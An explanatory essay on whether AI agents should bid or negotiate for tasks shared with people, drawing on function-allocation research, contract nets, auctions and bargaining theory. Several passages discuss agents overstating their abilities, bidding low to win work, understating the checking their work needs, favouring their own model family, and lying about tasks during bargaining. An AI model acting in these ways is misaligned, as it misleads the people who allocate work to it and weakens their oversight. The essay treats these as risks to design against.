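# Should AI agents negotiate for which tasks they take on from humans?

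## What it means for an AI agent to negotiate for its work

An AI agent is a program, today usually built on a large language model, that carries out multi-step work with little supervision. When people and agents share a list of tasks, a person or a rule has to decide who does what. One option is to let the agent ask for tasks, state terms for them, or bargain over its share of the work.

A programmer and a coding agent might have twelve tasks to divide between them. They include upgrading a software library in forty files, fixing a test that fails for no obvious reason, building a new login page, and asking the finance department what its monthly report should show. The agent suggests that it take the library and the failing test, and that the programmer talk to finance. It estimates that it could build the login page in an hour, with a nine-in-ten chance of passing every test. The programmer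 agrees to the suggestion but keeps the login page, having never built one in the new framework and wanting to learn how.

*Task allocation* is deciding which member of a team does which task. *Allocation authority* is the power to make or change that decision, and here the programmer has all of it. The agent's suggestion is a *proposal*. Its estimate for the login page is also a *bid*, which a team member makes to get a task by stating how well, how fast or at what cost they expect to do it. The *award* is the decision that gives a task to one bidder, and here the agent did not get the task.

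Doing tasks is separate from holding allocation authority. An agent could do eleven of the twelve tasks and have no authority if the programmer assigned each one. *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (2026) had people, and separately 21 language models, act as a manager who gives each of a series of projects to an AI worker or a human one, knowing how accurate each worker is likely to be and how much the human would enjoy the project. A language model in that position can give every project to the human, in which case AI holds all of the authority and does none of the work. Shneiderman (2020) drew a similar distinction for software in general, putting automation and human control on separate axes, so that a design can be high on both.

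### Four ways to divide the work

| Arrangement | Who decides | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Human assigns | A person, alone | An editor tells an AI assistant to check a book's footnotes and keeps the interviews |
| Agent proposes | A person, after the agent's suggestion | A calendar assistant offers to arrange three meetings; its user accepts two and arranges the third by phone |
| Open bidding | A rule, after people and agents bid | Support staff and a chatbot each state how soon they could answer a customer, and the earliest time wins |
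| Agent assigns | The agent | Dispatch software sends a courier to the next address, and no manager sees the choice first |

A human who assigns work to an AI can change the division of work during the task. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) examines switches that people initiated between complementary roles during a decision task. They switched repeatedly, and each switch changed the AI's share of the work.

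When an agent assigns the work, people can still have important tasks. In *Human Tool* (2026), a design for joint work, the system breaks a job into subtasks and decides whether the AI or a person should do each one. It calls on the person when a subtask needs something people do better, such as complex judgement or physical action, when the person has information the AI lacks, or when somebody has to authorise a step for reasons of safety, privacy or ethics. The person decides whether to authorise the step, but the system keeps allocation authority because it determines which steps need authorising.

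An agent negotiates for its work when it says who should do a task, its statement can change who gets the task, and another party can refuse before the work begins. The simplest case is the "agent proposes" arrangement, in which the agent makes one suggestion and gets one answer. Open bidding is also negotiation. It has a formal predecessor in the contract net, a protocol in which a manager announces a task, others bid, and the manager awards it. The other two arrangements are not negotiation, because one party decides and the other has no say.

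### From a fixed list to shared initiative

Engineers first treated the division of work between people and machines as a decision to make once, during design. Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) compared the abilities of people and machines in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, a report for the American board planning future air traffic control. They judged people better at detecting faint light and sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning from particular cases to general rules, and exercising judgement. They judged machines better in speed and force, routine work, brief storage of information, calculation, and doing many things at once.

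Later writers called this the MABA-MABA list, for "men are better at, machines are better at". *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) explains that, taken literally, the list means automating whatever a machine does better and leaving the rest to the operator. But Fitts and his colleagues warned that nobody could foresee what machines would later do. Language models now improvise, recall and generalise well enough that most of the listed human strengths no longer clearly separate people from machines.

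Fitts and colleagues' view of the work left to people has aged better. They wrote that people grow bored and inattentive, and sometimes fall asleep, during tasks with long stretches of inactivity. They concluded that machines should generally monitor people, not the reverse. A person whose whole job is to approve an agent's proposals is close to being a monitor. The parallel is imperfect because proposals may arrive every few minutes, but when the answer is nearly always "yes", reviewing them takes the same kind of attention that Fitts and colleagues expected to fail.

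In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, Dekker and Woods (2002) sharply criticized the list. They argued that comparing abilities and then swapping a machine in for a person cannot work, because automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. When the agent takes the library upgrade, the programmer has to review changes to forty files, a task that was not on the list. A comparison of who upgrades libraries faster leaves out this *checking time*, the human time needed to verify an agent's work. Dekker and Woods wanted designers to ask how people and machines can get along together instead of who does what.

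De Winter and Dodou defend Fitts's list as a scientific theory that explains which functions designers have in fact automated, not as a guide to engineering decisions. That defense may vindicate Fitts, but it gives little help to a team that still has to divide twelve tasks among its members. Negotiation answers part of the criticism of the list, since the team can revise the division each week as abilities change. It does not by itself answer the rest, because a bid for one task does not account for how the award will alter everybody else's work.

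A second line of research graded the machine's independence. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and set out ten levels, from full human control to full computer autonomy. The middle of the scale matters most for negotiation. At level five the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level six it selects an action and informs the person in time to stop it, so the work goes ahead if the person doesn't respond. However, the scale was made for the control of actions, and a single level can describe the programmer's case poorly, because the agent may run the library upgrade almost unsupervised while the programmer makes every decision about who gets which task.

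Research on *mixed-initiative* systems, in which either side may start an action, came closest to the present question. In James Allen's definition, the parties' roles are "opportunistically negotiated between them as the problem is being solved". Jiang and Arkin quote Allen in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction* but set a stricter condition for robots. They count initiative as mixed only when each member has the authority to intervene and seize control from the other. By that standard, they found many systems one-sided, because the person could take over from the robot but not the reverse. Negotiation requires less than this, since an agent can propose an allocation of tasks and wait for a response without having the power to impose it.

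How should a program choose between waiting, asking and acting? In 1999 Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, gave an answer in the form of a calculation. Horvitz's test system, LookOut, processed incoming email and estimated the probability $p$ that the user wanted to schedule something. Acting has one value if the user does want the service and another if not, and so does holding back. Let $b$ be the gain from acting, compared with holding back, when the user wants the service, and let $c$ be the loss from acting when the user does not. Acting has the higher expected value when $pb > (1-p)c$, so the threshold is

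$$p^* = \frac{c}{b+c}.$$

Suppose that opening an unwanted calendar window does 0.1 units of harm and opening a wanted one brings 0.3 units of benefit. LookOut should then open the window if the probability that the user wants it is above 0.25, so fairly weak evidence is enough. If the harm is 0.9 and the benefit is 0.1, the probability should be above 0.9. LookOut could also ask the user first, which makes sense at middling probabilities because a question does less harm there than a wrong guess.

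When LookOut asks the user whether it should do a task, it is making a small proposal that the user may decline. Two features of its calculation carry over to agents that claim larger tasks. First, it counts only benefits and drawbacks for the user, not anything the agent or its maker might gain. Second, the system estimates $p$ itself. If the estimate is too high, the system acts when it should have asked, and the user cannot refuse beforehand.

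### How agents get their work in late 2026

Coding agents mostly get work in superficially similar ways. A person may assign the agent an *issue*, a written description of a bug or a wanted feature, as they would a colleague. This involves no negotiation unless the agent can hand the issue back or suggest somebody else for it.

In other cases the agent drafts a plan and waits for approval before it changes any files. Most such plans cover how to do a task the agent already has, although waiting for approval looks more like bargaining. A plan counts as negotiation over work when it divides the steps, for example by leaving the choice of a database to the programmer and assigning the rest to the agent. Approval is weaker evidence that the programmer agrees to that division if people approve plans readily.

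An agent may also start work unasked, when a test fails overnight or a scheduled run begins. If it repairs the fault and then presents the result, it has assigned itself the task. A person can still reject the repair in the morning, but only after the agent has done the work and someone has had to check it. If the agent instead reports the fault and offers to repair it, it is proposing the task.

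Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, teaches a mixture of these in a course on teams of people and agents. Every person and agent gets a defined role on one roster. People always set the team's goal, and an agent that has the goal in writing can bring the team useful work towards it. In one exercise, the learner describes a project and the people on it, then asks an agent to propose the roster: who leads each job, who prepares it, how often it runs and how the team checks it. The roster has to include "one shared AI agent like you", so the agent drafts its own share of the work.

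This is a clear case of "agent proposes." The prompt also tells the agent to leave every decision that needs judgement to a person and to list those decisions, so the agent makes the first proposal about the limits of its own role. A learner who skims the draft may miss a decision that the agent left out. However, the course also has learners mark one job that they would not hand to an agent yet. This is a simple form of *reserved task*, one that stays with a person regardless of the bids. The course also asks who on the team would accept or reject an agent's unrequested proposal. If a team has no answer, the agent can make proposals but nobody is responsible for responding to them.

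Researchers writing about human-agent teams tend to expect more negotiation. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of experiments, covers people who delegate to agents and agents that delegate to people when they cannot finish a task or lack confidence. It describes delegation settled by interactive negotiation as an "inevitable trend", which is a forecast rather than a result of the experiments. Yurrita, Dell'Anna and colleagues (2026) are more guarded in *Developing Guidelines for Human-LLM Agent Teams*. They drew 24 guidelines from a workshop with 15 experts and from 93 published studies, including one that people and agents should share the initiative in coordinating interdependent tasks. The experts wanted the person to stay in control overall, but accepted that control sometimes shifts and that the team then needs a proper handover.

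### Why the choice is hard

Fitts and colleagues suggested that when work is divided among people, the best-informed person should decide, other things being equal. Pilots have direct information about fuel and ice on the wings, and air traffic controllers have it about traffic over a wide area, so each should decide different matters. The same principle gives a programmer some reason to listen to an agent. The agent, or the record of its earlier runs, may be the best source on how well it will handle a certain kind of failing test, and a programmer who ignores that source has to guess.

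An agent's bid may be unreliable, though. A company that charges by use earns more when its agent takes more tasks, and training that rewards finished work could favour agents that overstate their abilities. Even an agent without these biases can misjudge what it can do. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling Human-AI Teaming*, warn that AI teammates sometimes cater to what users expect and so create false confidence. Yurrita and colleagues want agents to tell their teammates about their capabilities and limitations, but state that their guidelines assume a model with the technical ability to follow them. Whether an agent has that ability is the main difficulty with bids, because a bid is useful only if its stated chances of success match the actual success rate, a property known as *calibration*.

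Even if the agent accurately estimated how long the login page would take and its chance of passing the tests, those estimates would not cover the programmer's reason for keeping the task. Fitts and colleagues observed that active work helps people learn and stay proficient. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating industrial processes may expand the problems with human operators instead of removing them, and examined the usual arrangement in which the operator remains responsible for abnormal conditions. A programmer who has never built a login page is badly placed to repair one at night, or to judge the agent's next bid for one. Lou and colleagues also point out that an AI cannot be entirely responsible for what it decides or does. If the login page fails, a person has to answer for it, regardless of who built it or who assigned the work.

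## How contract nets and auctions divide tasks

Open bidding awards tasks by a rule, which somebody has to set before bidding starts. The best-known set of rules is the contract net. Smith designed it for a network of computers with no central controller, and *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) simulates it on a system that maps vehicle traffic over a wide area. The computers needed each other because some had sensors but little processing power, while others had processing power but no sensors.

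### From announcement to report

A computer with a task to hand out is the task's *manager*, and the computer that carries it out is the *contractor*. The same computer can manage one task while working as contractor on another.

The manager begins by announcing a short description of the task, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid must include, and a deadline. In the traffic system, a manager that needed sensor data accepted bids only from computers that had a sensor and were in the right area. Each bid had to give the bidder's position and the name and type of its sensors.

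In a team of people and agents, eligibility conditions can reserve a task for people. If every data deletion is announced with the condition "must be a person", the agent cannot win one, however little time it asks for. The information required in a bid also affects who wins a task. If bids contain only minutes of work, a programmer's wish to learn a new framework cannot affect the award.

Each potential contractor ranks the announcements it has received, for which it can use its own criteria, and bids when it is free to start work. For example, a traffic manager needed different types of sensor spread across its area, whereas the best manager for a sensor was the nearest. Smith's definition of negotiation requires that information flow both ways, that each party judge it from its own perspective, and that each select the other. Bids are binding because a right to refuse would have meant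 extra messages, so a contractor that wins two tasks does both, in the order the awards arrive.

When nobody bids, the manager can ask for an immediate reply, and the others answer that they are busy, are ineligible, or rank the task too low. If everyone is busy, the manager waits and announces the task again, and if everyone is ineligible, it can loosen the conditions. A programmer whose agents all ignore a task would also want to know why, since an agent that lacks a permission needs different help from one that has run out of capacity.

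The manager ranks bids as they arrive and awards the task as soon as one is satisfactory. The designer defines "satisfactory" for each type of task. If the deadline passes without a satisfactory bid, the manager can take the best bid so far or announce the task again. The contractor then does the work and sends a report, or several interim reports for a long task. The manager can terminate the contract early.

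A contractor may divide its task and announce the parts, which makes it the manager of those parts and gives it authority over who does them. For example, an agent that wins the job of building a login page can subcontract half of it and choose who does that half. The original manager can terminate the contract, which also ends the subcontracts, but it doesn't choose the subcontractors.

Smith also allowed two shortcuts. A manager that already knows the right contractor can send it a *directed contract* without announcing the task, and the contractor may refuse and give a reason. This is close to "human assigns", with a right to hand the task back. In the other shortcut, an idle computer advertises what it can do and what sort of task it is looking for. Smith meant this for busy networks, where free workers are scarcer than tasks. This is the closest the protocol comes to an agent asking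 for work, but in a team with cheap agents, free agents outnumber tasks, so a person with ten idle agents has little use for ten offers of help.

### The cheapest division

Smith left each designer to decide what makes one bid better than another. A common choice is to look for the division with the lowest total cost. Let $c_{ij}$ be the cost when member $i$ does task $j$, and let $x_{ij}$ be 1 if member $i$ gets task $j$ and 0 otherwise. The *assignment problem* is then

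$$\min \sum_i \sum_j c_{ij}x_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i x_{ij}=1 \ \text{for every task } j.$$

The condition means each task goes to exactly one member. Many textbook versions also limit each member to one task, which would not suit a team with more tasks than members. If members have no limit on how much they can take, and the cost of a task does not depend on who does the others, the problem is easy to solve by giving each task to the member who can do it at the lowest cost.

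The hard part is deciding what to count as a cost. The cost of an agent's work should include the time a human spends checking it, which is the task's *checking cost*. The table gives invented figures, in minutes, for one person and one agent with four tasks.

| Task | Human does it | Agent does it | Human checks the agent's work | Agent's work plus checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write tests | 60 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
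| Sort bug reports | 30 | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Approve a data deletion | 20 | 5 | 30 | 35 |
| Call a customer | 15 | 40 | 5 | 45 |

Suppose the agent and the person each bid only the time they would spend doing a task. The agent wins the tests, the bug reports and the deletion, and the person gets the customer call. The winning bids add up to 10 + 15 + 5 + 15 = 45 minutes. The person must also spend 10 + 5 + 30 = 45 minutes checking the agent's three tasks, so the division takes 90 minutes in total.

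Now suppose the agent's bids include checking. The agent still wins the tests and the bug reports, at 20 minutes each. The person wins the deletion, with a bid of 20 minutes against the agent's 35, and also wins the call. The total is 20 + 20 + 20 + 15 = 75 minutes. The person also works less, 50 minutes instead of 60.

The deletion moved to a person because checking the agent's approval takes longer than approving the deletion directly. Either way, a person has to look through the data, but someone checking the agent's approval also has to work out why the agent thought the data was safe to delete. Counting only the agent's own time, the agent looked quicker on this task than on any other.

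These totals treat a minute of the agent's time as equal to a minute of the person's, which is seldom right. Suppose an agent minute counts as $w$ human minutes. Giving the customer call to the agent then takes the equivalent of $40w + 5$ human minutes, which is less than the person's 15 whenever $w$ is less than a quarter. If agent time is nearly free, the division with the lowest total gives the call to the agent, even though the agent is slower at it. The deletion stays with the person for any value of $w$, since the check alone takes 30 minutes. As agents get cheaper, $w$ falls and checking makes up more of the total for the tasks they are given, so a bid that omits checking becomes a less accurate estimate of that total.

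The sum also leaves out how the customer feels about talking to a machine. A team that cares about this can add it to the agent's cost or reserve the call for a human.

### When one task changes the cost of another

Separate bids work badly when tasks interact. Suppose the customer's complaint is somewhere in the bug reports. A person who has sorted the reports can make the call in 15 minutes, but one who hasn't needs another 20 minutes to read up first. The 75-minute division now takes 95 minutes. If the person both sorted the reports and made the call, the total would be 85 minutes. Separate bids would still assign the reports to the agent, because it can sort them in 20 minutes and the person needs 30.

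In *The Power of Sequential Single-Item Auctions for Agent Coordination*, Koenig, Tovey and colleagues (2006) analysed the same difficulty for robots that must visit a set of places with little total travel. Visiting two neighbouring places takes less travel than the sum of a robot's distances to each, since a robot that has reached one is already close to the other. If the places are on opposite sides of the robot, visiting both takes more travel than that sum. Koenig and colleagues compared three kinds of auction.

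In *parallel* auctions, every robot bids on every place at once, as if it would visit nothing else. The total distance traveled can be arbitrarily worse than the best possible. In the proof, each robot starts a distance $x$ from a different place, and the places are in a row one unit apart. With 10 robots and $x = 100$, a parallel auction sends each robot to its own place, for a total distance of 1,000, while one robot could visit all ten places by traveling only 109.

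In a *sequential* auction, each round awards one place to the robot that made the lowest bid on any place, and then all the robots bid again. Each bid is now the distance that the place would add to the robot's route through the places it has already won. In one of their examples, a robot has a place two units away on either side and a third place one unit beyond one of them. It first bids 2, 2 and 3. Once it has won the nearer place on the side with two places, it bids 4 for the place on the opposite side but only 1 for the third place.

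*Combinatorial* auctions let robots bid on whole sets of places and always find the best division, but the number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of places. The programmer's twelve tasks can form 4,095 sets, and although software could bid on each one, no programmer would.

For the robots, the sequential auction is a good compromise. Koenig and colleagues proved that it never makes them travel more than twice the shortest possible total distance, and found cases in which they travel one and a half times that distance. But the proof assumes that a given journey takes every robot the same effort. That assumption doesn't hold for people and agents, since the reason for dividing work between them is that the same task takes them different amounts of effort.

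The four tasks show how a sequential auction can go wrong. Including checking time, the lowest bids for the tests, the bug reports and the deletion are 20 minutes each, so these are assigned before the call, for which the person bids 35 minutes. The agent already has the bug reports by then, and the total is 95 minutes. If the call had been assigned first, the person would have bid only 10 more minutes for the bug reports, because the two tasks take 45 minutes together.

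Awarding tasks in a better order can help. *Agent Coordination with Regret Clearing* (Koenig, 2008) tested awarding the task with the largest gap between the best and second-best outcome first. This lowered the team's costs in three of four experimental settings. Suppose the agent has room for only one more task. If it wins the bug reports first, the person has to write the tests, and the two tasks take 80 minutes. The gap between the bids is 40 minutes for the tests and 10 for the bug reports, so the new order awards the tests to the agent first. The person then handles the bug reports, and the two tasks take 50 minutes.

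A programmer might see at once that the bug reports and the call belong together. This is a reason to let people group tasks before bidding starts or overrule the result.

### Why the second-best price makes honesty pay

So far the bids have been honest, but a bidder who receives whatever they bid has a reason to ask for more. If the agent can sort the bug reports in 15 minutes and expects the person to bid 30, it can bid 29 and still win. If the person bids lower than expected, the agent may lose a task it would have finished sooner than the person.

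In *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, Vickrey (1961) proposed that the best bid still win but the second-best bid set the payment. In a task auction, the lowest bidder therefore does the work and receives the amount of the next-lowest bid.

Let $c$ be a bidder's true cost and $m$ the lowest bid from anyone else. A winning bidder is paid $m$ and gains $m - c$, so its own bid affects only whether it wins. Winning is worthwhile when $c$ is less than $m$, and a bid of exactly $c$ wins in just those cases. In the bug report example, leaving checking aside, the agent's cost is 15 and the lowest rival bid is 30. The agent receives 30 for any bid below 30, so it gains no more by asking for 29 than by asking for 15. If it bids 35, it loses the task and misses a gain of 15. If its true cost were 40, a bid of 25 would win the task but leave it with a loss of 10. Bidding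 its true cost is the best strategy whatever the others do, so a bidder need not spend time guessing at rival bids.

Nisan and Ronen (2001), in *Algorithmic Mechanism Design*, applied this rule to a list of tasks. Each task goes to the member who reports the shortest time, and the payment is the second-shortest time reported. They proved that truthful reporting is the only dominant strategy, meaning the only one that is best whatever others report. The rule minimises total work, but a team may care more about when the last task is finished. With $n$ members, finishing can take up to $n$ times as long as the shortest possible time. For one person and one agent, that is twice as long, and they showed that no truthful rule of this kind can guarantee better unless it uses randomness.

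The rule gives each bidder a reason to be honest about its own time, but not about the time someone else spends checking its work. If the agent estimates the checking time itself, it gains by understating it, so the person or the rule should add that time, based on records of earlier checks. For the tests, the rule would add 10 minutes of checking to the agent's bid of 10 and compare the total of 20 with the person's 60. The agent would receive 50, the highest bid with which it could still have won, so bidding its true time remains its best strategy.

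With checking added in this way, the payments that keep the bids honest total 155 minutes' worth for four tasks that take the two bidders 60 minutes. Ausubel and Milgrom note in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* that sellers in this type of buying auction generally receive a premium, and that hardly anyone uses the version for several items at once in practice.

They also describe tricks a bidder can use when it values items as a set. In one of their examples, a bidder who should lose enters under two names, bids far above each item's true value, and wins both items for free. Setting up a second AI agent costs very little, so whoever runs a market for related tasks would have to know which agents belong to the same owner.

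### What payment, failure and speed do to the rule

Nisan and Ronen assume that every bidder values payment in a common currency and tries to maximise what it receives minus the cost of the work. An AI agent's reward could be a computing budget, a better reputation or a share of later tasks, or its maker could receive money. None of these makes honesty the best strategy unless the agent's behaviour responds to it. Koenig and colleagues set the issue aside for robots because one designer controls both the auction and the robots' preferences, but a firm that rents an agent from another company controls the auction and, at most, the agent's instructions.

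Suppose instead that the agent gains from every task it wins, perhaps because its maker charges by use, and so bids zero for everything. If the rule adds checking time to the agent's bid, the agent still loses the deletion, because its total of 30 minutes is more than the person's 20. But it wins the customer call with a total of 5 minutes, and the call then takes 45 minutes of the team's time instead of 15. Adding checking time therefore helps keep the agent from winning tasks that take long to check, but does little for the others.

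People do not fit the model well either. A salaried programmer who wins a task usually gets more work for the same pay, and so has a reason to bid high on tedious tasks and low on interesting ones. A team could award points instead, but if the points can't be exchanged for anything, nobody has a reason to bid honestly. I would hesitate to blame the programmer, since giving work to the lowest bidder makes little sense when the bidders are on fixed salaries.

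Smith's protocol also has no penalty for failure. A manager that notices a contractor has failed announces the task again, whereas a human contractor who fails may lose pay or reputation. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, point out that language-model agents usually exist for one task and then disappear, so they can't be penalised later. They propose a contract that limits how much computing, money and time an agent may use and stops the agent when it reaches any limit. An agent that subcontracts cannot hand out more than its own budget. They cite a team that was billed $47,000 after two agents spent eleven days asking each other for clarification.

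Such limits cap what an agent can spend, but not the harm from deleting the wrong data. The team bears that harm, so the award rule has to account for it. If a wrong deletion would take 3,000 minutes to fix, the 30-minute check saves time on average when it prevents an error in more than one case in a hundred. Whoever runs the auction therefore needs a credible estimate of the error rate, but agents' bids tend to be overconfident.

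A manager in the contract net may award a task as soon as a satisfactory bid arrives. This saves time among computers, but in a mixed team it favors the agent, which bids within seconds while the person may be in a meeting. Suppose any bid under 40 minutes, including checking, is satisfactory. The agent's bid of 35 minutes for the deletion then wins before the person can offer 20. Smith also let only idle computers bid, and a person with a full calendar is almost never idle. A mixed team would do better to hold every award until the deadline, or to let people file standing bids for common types of task.

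Bidding also takes up the person's time. If the person spends four minutes estimating each of the four tasks, the total is 16 minutes, more than the 15 saved by including checking time. A standing instruction that the agent writes tests and sorts bug reports while a person handles deletions and calls produces the same division without bidding. Bidding is more useful when tasks are large, or when the time they take changes too often for a standing instruction to work.

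### Markets built for language models

Recent systems have revived these ideas for language models, but none of the tests described below had a human bidder. Nor did the earlier work, in which Smith used computers and Koenig and colleagues used robots. The evidence is therefore about how software trades with software, and the effects of slow bids, salaries and human checking in these markets remain untested.

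The most detailed experiment is Diagon, a test market in which AI agents hire one another. Liu, Shang and Jin (2026), in *Diagon*, filled it with 25 agents running on five inexpensive models, each agent with one of five specialities such as data science or document work. The 234 tasks came from existing benchmarks. Each round has eight steps:

1. Every agent receives tasks from its client.
2. It posts them on the market, since it may not do them itself.
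3. Other agents submit sealed bids, each with a price and a written plan.
4. The poster picks a winner by price, plan and reputation, or rejects all the bids.
5. The winner does the work at its own expense.
6. The poster inspects the result and pays between half the winning bid and all of it.
7. The poster collects the client's reward.
8. The market records the payment and updates both agents' reputations.

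Every six rounds, the market removes the poorest agent and copies the richest. Payment therefore affects which agents remain, but this does not show that any single agent cares about money. The winner receives its own bid rather than the second-best, so the argument for honest bidding does not apply.

Liu and colleagues compared the market with a condition in which every agent did its own tasks. Trade produced higher-quality work and 1.58 times as much surplus per completed task, where surplus is the quality-adjusted value of the work minus the cost of computing. This supports the basic case for bidding, that it can move work to the agents who do it better, at least when their skills differ.

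Payment worked less well. Posters recognised excellent work and obvious failures but judged middling work badly. For tasks that scored above zero but below half marks, payment correlated only weakly with quality (0.16). Posters also underpaid for 14% of the adequate work. These agents couldn't see the benchmark scores, much as a person must judge an agent's work without an answer key. Telling agents to be honest or collaborative did not consistently reduce these problems.

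When agents in the market could see their trading partners' model families, trade between families fell sharply, with no gain in quality or wealth. If agents in a mixed team also favored their own family, one with work to subcontract might pass over a better-suited person or model from another family. When the market replaced agents six times as fast, both quality and wealth fell.

Bidding was expensive in Diagon too. Each decision to bid, choose or pay used computing, and the payment for a single task could not cover the cost, so Liu and colleagues had to bundle ten similar units of work into each contract. If bidding on single tasks is too expensive for software, it is unlikely to suit people, whose time costs far more.

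COALESCE addresses a narrower choice, whether an agent should do a subtask itself or hire another agent. Bhatt, Del Rosario and colleagues (2025), in *COALESCE*, replace the back-and-forth of the contract net with a calculation. The agent adds up the full cost of hiring:

$$C_{\text{external}} = P + C_{\text{communication}} + C_{\text{verification}} + C_{\text{integration}} + C_{\text{risk}} + C_{\text{delay}},$$

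where $P$ is the contractor's price. It weighs this cost alongside reliability, speed and security, and compares hiring with doing the work itself. The risk term is the value of the task multiplied by the chance that at least one thing goes wrong: a failure, a security breach or poor quality. If each has a 5% chance, and they are independent, the risk cost is about 14% of the task's value. The verification term is a checking cost, and a team could use the same formula with a person's minutes in that place.

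The formula is more useful than the results. Bhatt and colleagues report savings of 41.8% in simulation and 20.3% on 240 tasks for language models. In the second test, however, doing a task locally cost $0.00002 and hiring a contractor cost between $0.80 and $2.00, at least 40,000 times as much. It is hard to see how hiring at those prices could save money. Random exploration made the agent hire an arbitrary contractor about one time in ten, and in a run without it the saving fell to 1.9%. At the stated prices, the simpler reading of this drop is that the agent was right to keep the work, although Bhatt and colleagues take it to mean that agents must experiment to discover good contractors.

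*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, is the only one of these designs that lets people bid. It describes market hubs where clients advertise tasks and agents or humans submit competing bids. Bidders would use digital certificates to show their skills. The winning bid would become a contract with agreed checks and automatic penalties. The contract would also protect the contractor, with compensation if the client cancels and a right to renegotiate if circumstances change.

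Tomašev and colleagues prefer many hubs to one central register because they doubt that a single register could scale to the whole web. That concern hardly applies to a programmer with three agents, who can keep the register in a spreadsheet. Other parts of the proposal suit small teams better. Before any bidding starts, they would make checking easier by splitting a task until someone can verify each piece. They also accept that small, routine tasks should skip the process, because negotiating, contracting and verifying can take more effort than the task is worth. And they let the choice of bidder reflect wider aims, such as preserving human skill.

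In Smith's contract net, a computer could only bid by filling in the form the manager had specified. Tomašev and colleagues depart most from Smith by expecting language models to discuss a task in ordinary language before anyone commits, with people taking part directly or through an assistant that speaks for them. The agent could then ask whether the deletion can wait until a backup exists, which might shorten the check from 30 minutes to 5 and change who should do the work.

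## Bargaining over tasks by offer and counter-offer

An agent that asks whether a data deletion can wait for a backup is proposing a change to the task. If the programmer replies with a different change, the two are bargaining. Unlike an auction, bargaining has no rule that picks a winner, and it ends only when both sides accept the same division of tasks or one of them walks away. The division each side can get depends on its *disagreement outcome*, meaning what happens to the tasks if they fail to agree. A programmer who could do the deletion in 20 minutes can turn down a poor offer, but one who has lost access to the database may have to accept it.

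The best-known theory of bargaining over tasks comes from Rosenschein and Zlotkin's book *Rules of Encounter* (1994). Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996) set out the part on tasks in full in *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains*. They considered machines with different owners, such as two telephone companies' computers sharing message traffic, and looked for rules that would give no owner a reason to build a deceitful machine. An agent rented from another company is in much the same position as these machines.

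### What each side gains from a deal

Each side begins with a set of tasks that it has to get done, and a *deal* redistributes all of them. Let $c(X)$ be the cost of doing a set of tasks $X$. If side $k$ begins with the tasks $T_k$ and ends up with $D_k$, its gain is

$$g_k = c(T_k) - c(D_k).$$

If the talks fail, each side does its original tasks and gains nothing, so neither should accept a deal that gives it a negative gain. Under the theory, the two sides choose the remaining deal with the largest product of gains, $g_1 \times g_2$, which is zero if one side gets all the benefit. Nash proved that maximising this product is the only solution that meets five conditions, including that two sides in identical positions gain equally. His proof requires a continuous range of deals, which indivisible tasks don't offer, so Zlotkin and Rosenschein use the product as a reasonable standard.

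Suppose two couriers start from a post office on a straight road. One house is a mile to the east and another is two miles to the west. Each courier has one letter for each house and must return to the post office, so each would walk 2 + 4 = 6 miles alone.

| Deal | A walks | B walks | A's gain | B's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A goes east, B goes west | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| A goes west, B goes east | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
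| A does everything | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| B does everything | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| No deal | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two deals tie, so a coin toss decides between them and each courier can expect a gain of 3 miles.

The couriers could reach this result by making concessions. In each round, both make an offer at the same time, and neither may demand more than before. They agree when one offers the other at least as much as the other is asking for. If neither concedes, the talks end without a deal.

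Zlotkin and Rosenschein use a test from the economist Zeuthen to decide who should concede. Each side works out how much it would lose by accepting the other's offer, as a share of what it would lose if the talks failed. The side with the smaller share concedes because it has less reason to risk a breakdown. At first each courier proposes that the other do everything. Each would lose all 6 miles of its gain by accepting, the same as in a breakdown, so the shares are equal and both concede. Each then offers to take the eastern house, which would gain it 4 miles, while the other's offer would gain it 2. Both shares are now a half, so both concede again and offer to walk west. Each is now offering more than the other asks for, and they toss the coin.

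The couriers can easily agree on costs because a mile counts the same for both. Zlotkin and Rosenschein use the same cost function for every side, which a person and an agent seldom have. A person's cost also depends on how much they enjoy the work, not just on how long it takes. In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, 200 people assigned projects to a human or an AI, and they treated about 3.5 points of the human's enjoyment as worth one point of accuracy. In a second study with 600 people, it was about 3 points for low-stakes projects and 6 for high-stakes ones. These people were judging somebody else's enjoyment, and a programmer bargaining over their own week might give it more weight. The agent can't look up that weight, so it has to rely on what the programmer says.

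### Three lies about the task list

Even with known costs, each side may misstate which tasks it has. Zlotkin and Rosenschein distinguish three lies.

A courier can *hide* a task. Suppose A doesn't mention the letter for the eastern house, so A appears to face only the 4-mile walk west. Sending A west seems to save A nothing, while sending A east and B west seems to save each of them 2 miles, so the second deal has the larger product. A goes east, secretly delivers the hidden letter too, and actually gains 4 miles instead of an expected 3. B's gain falls from an expected 3 to 2.

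A courier can also invent a *phantom*, a task that doesn't exist. A claims to have a letter for a house three miles beyond the eastern one. B won't go that way, because an 8-mile walk is longer than the 6 miles B would walk alone. A therefore gets the eastern side, walks only to the first house, and again gains 4, since nobody is there to see that A went no further.

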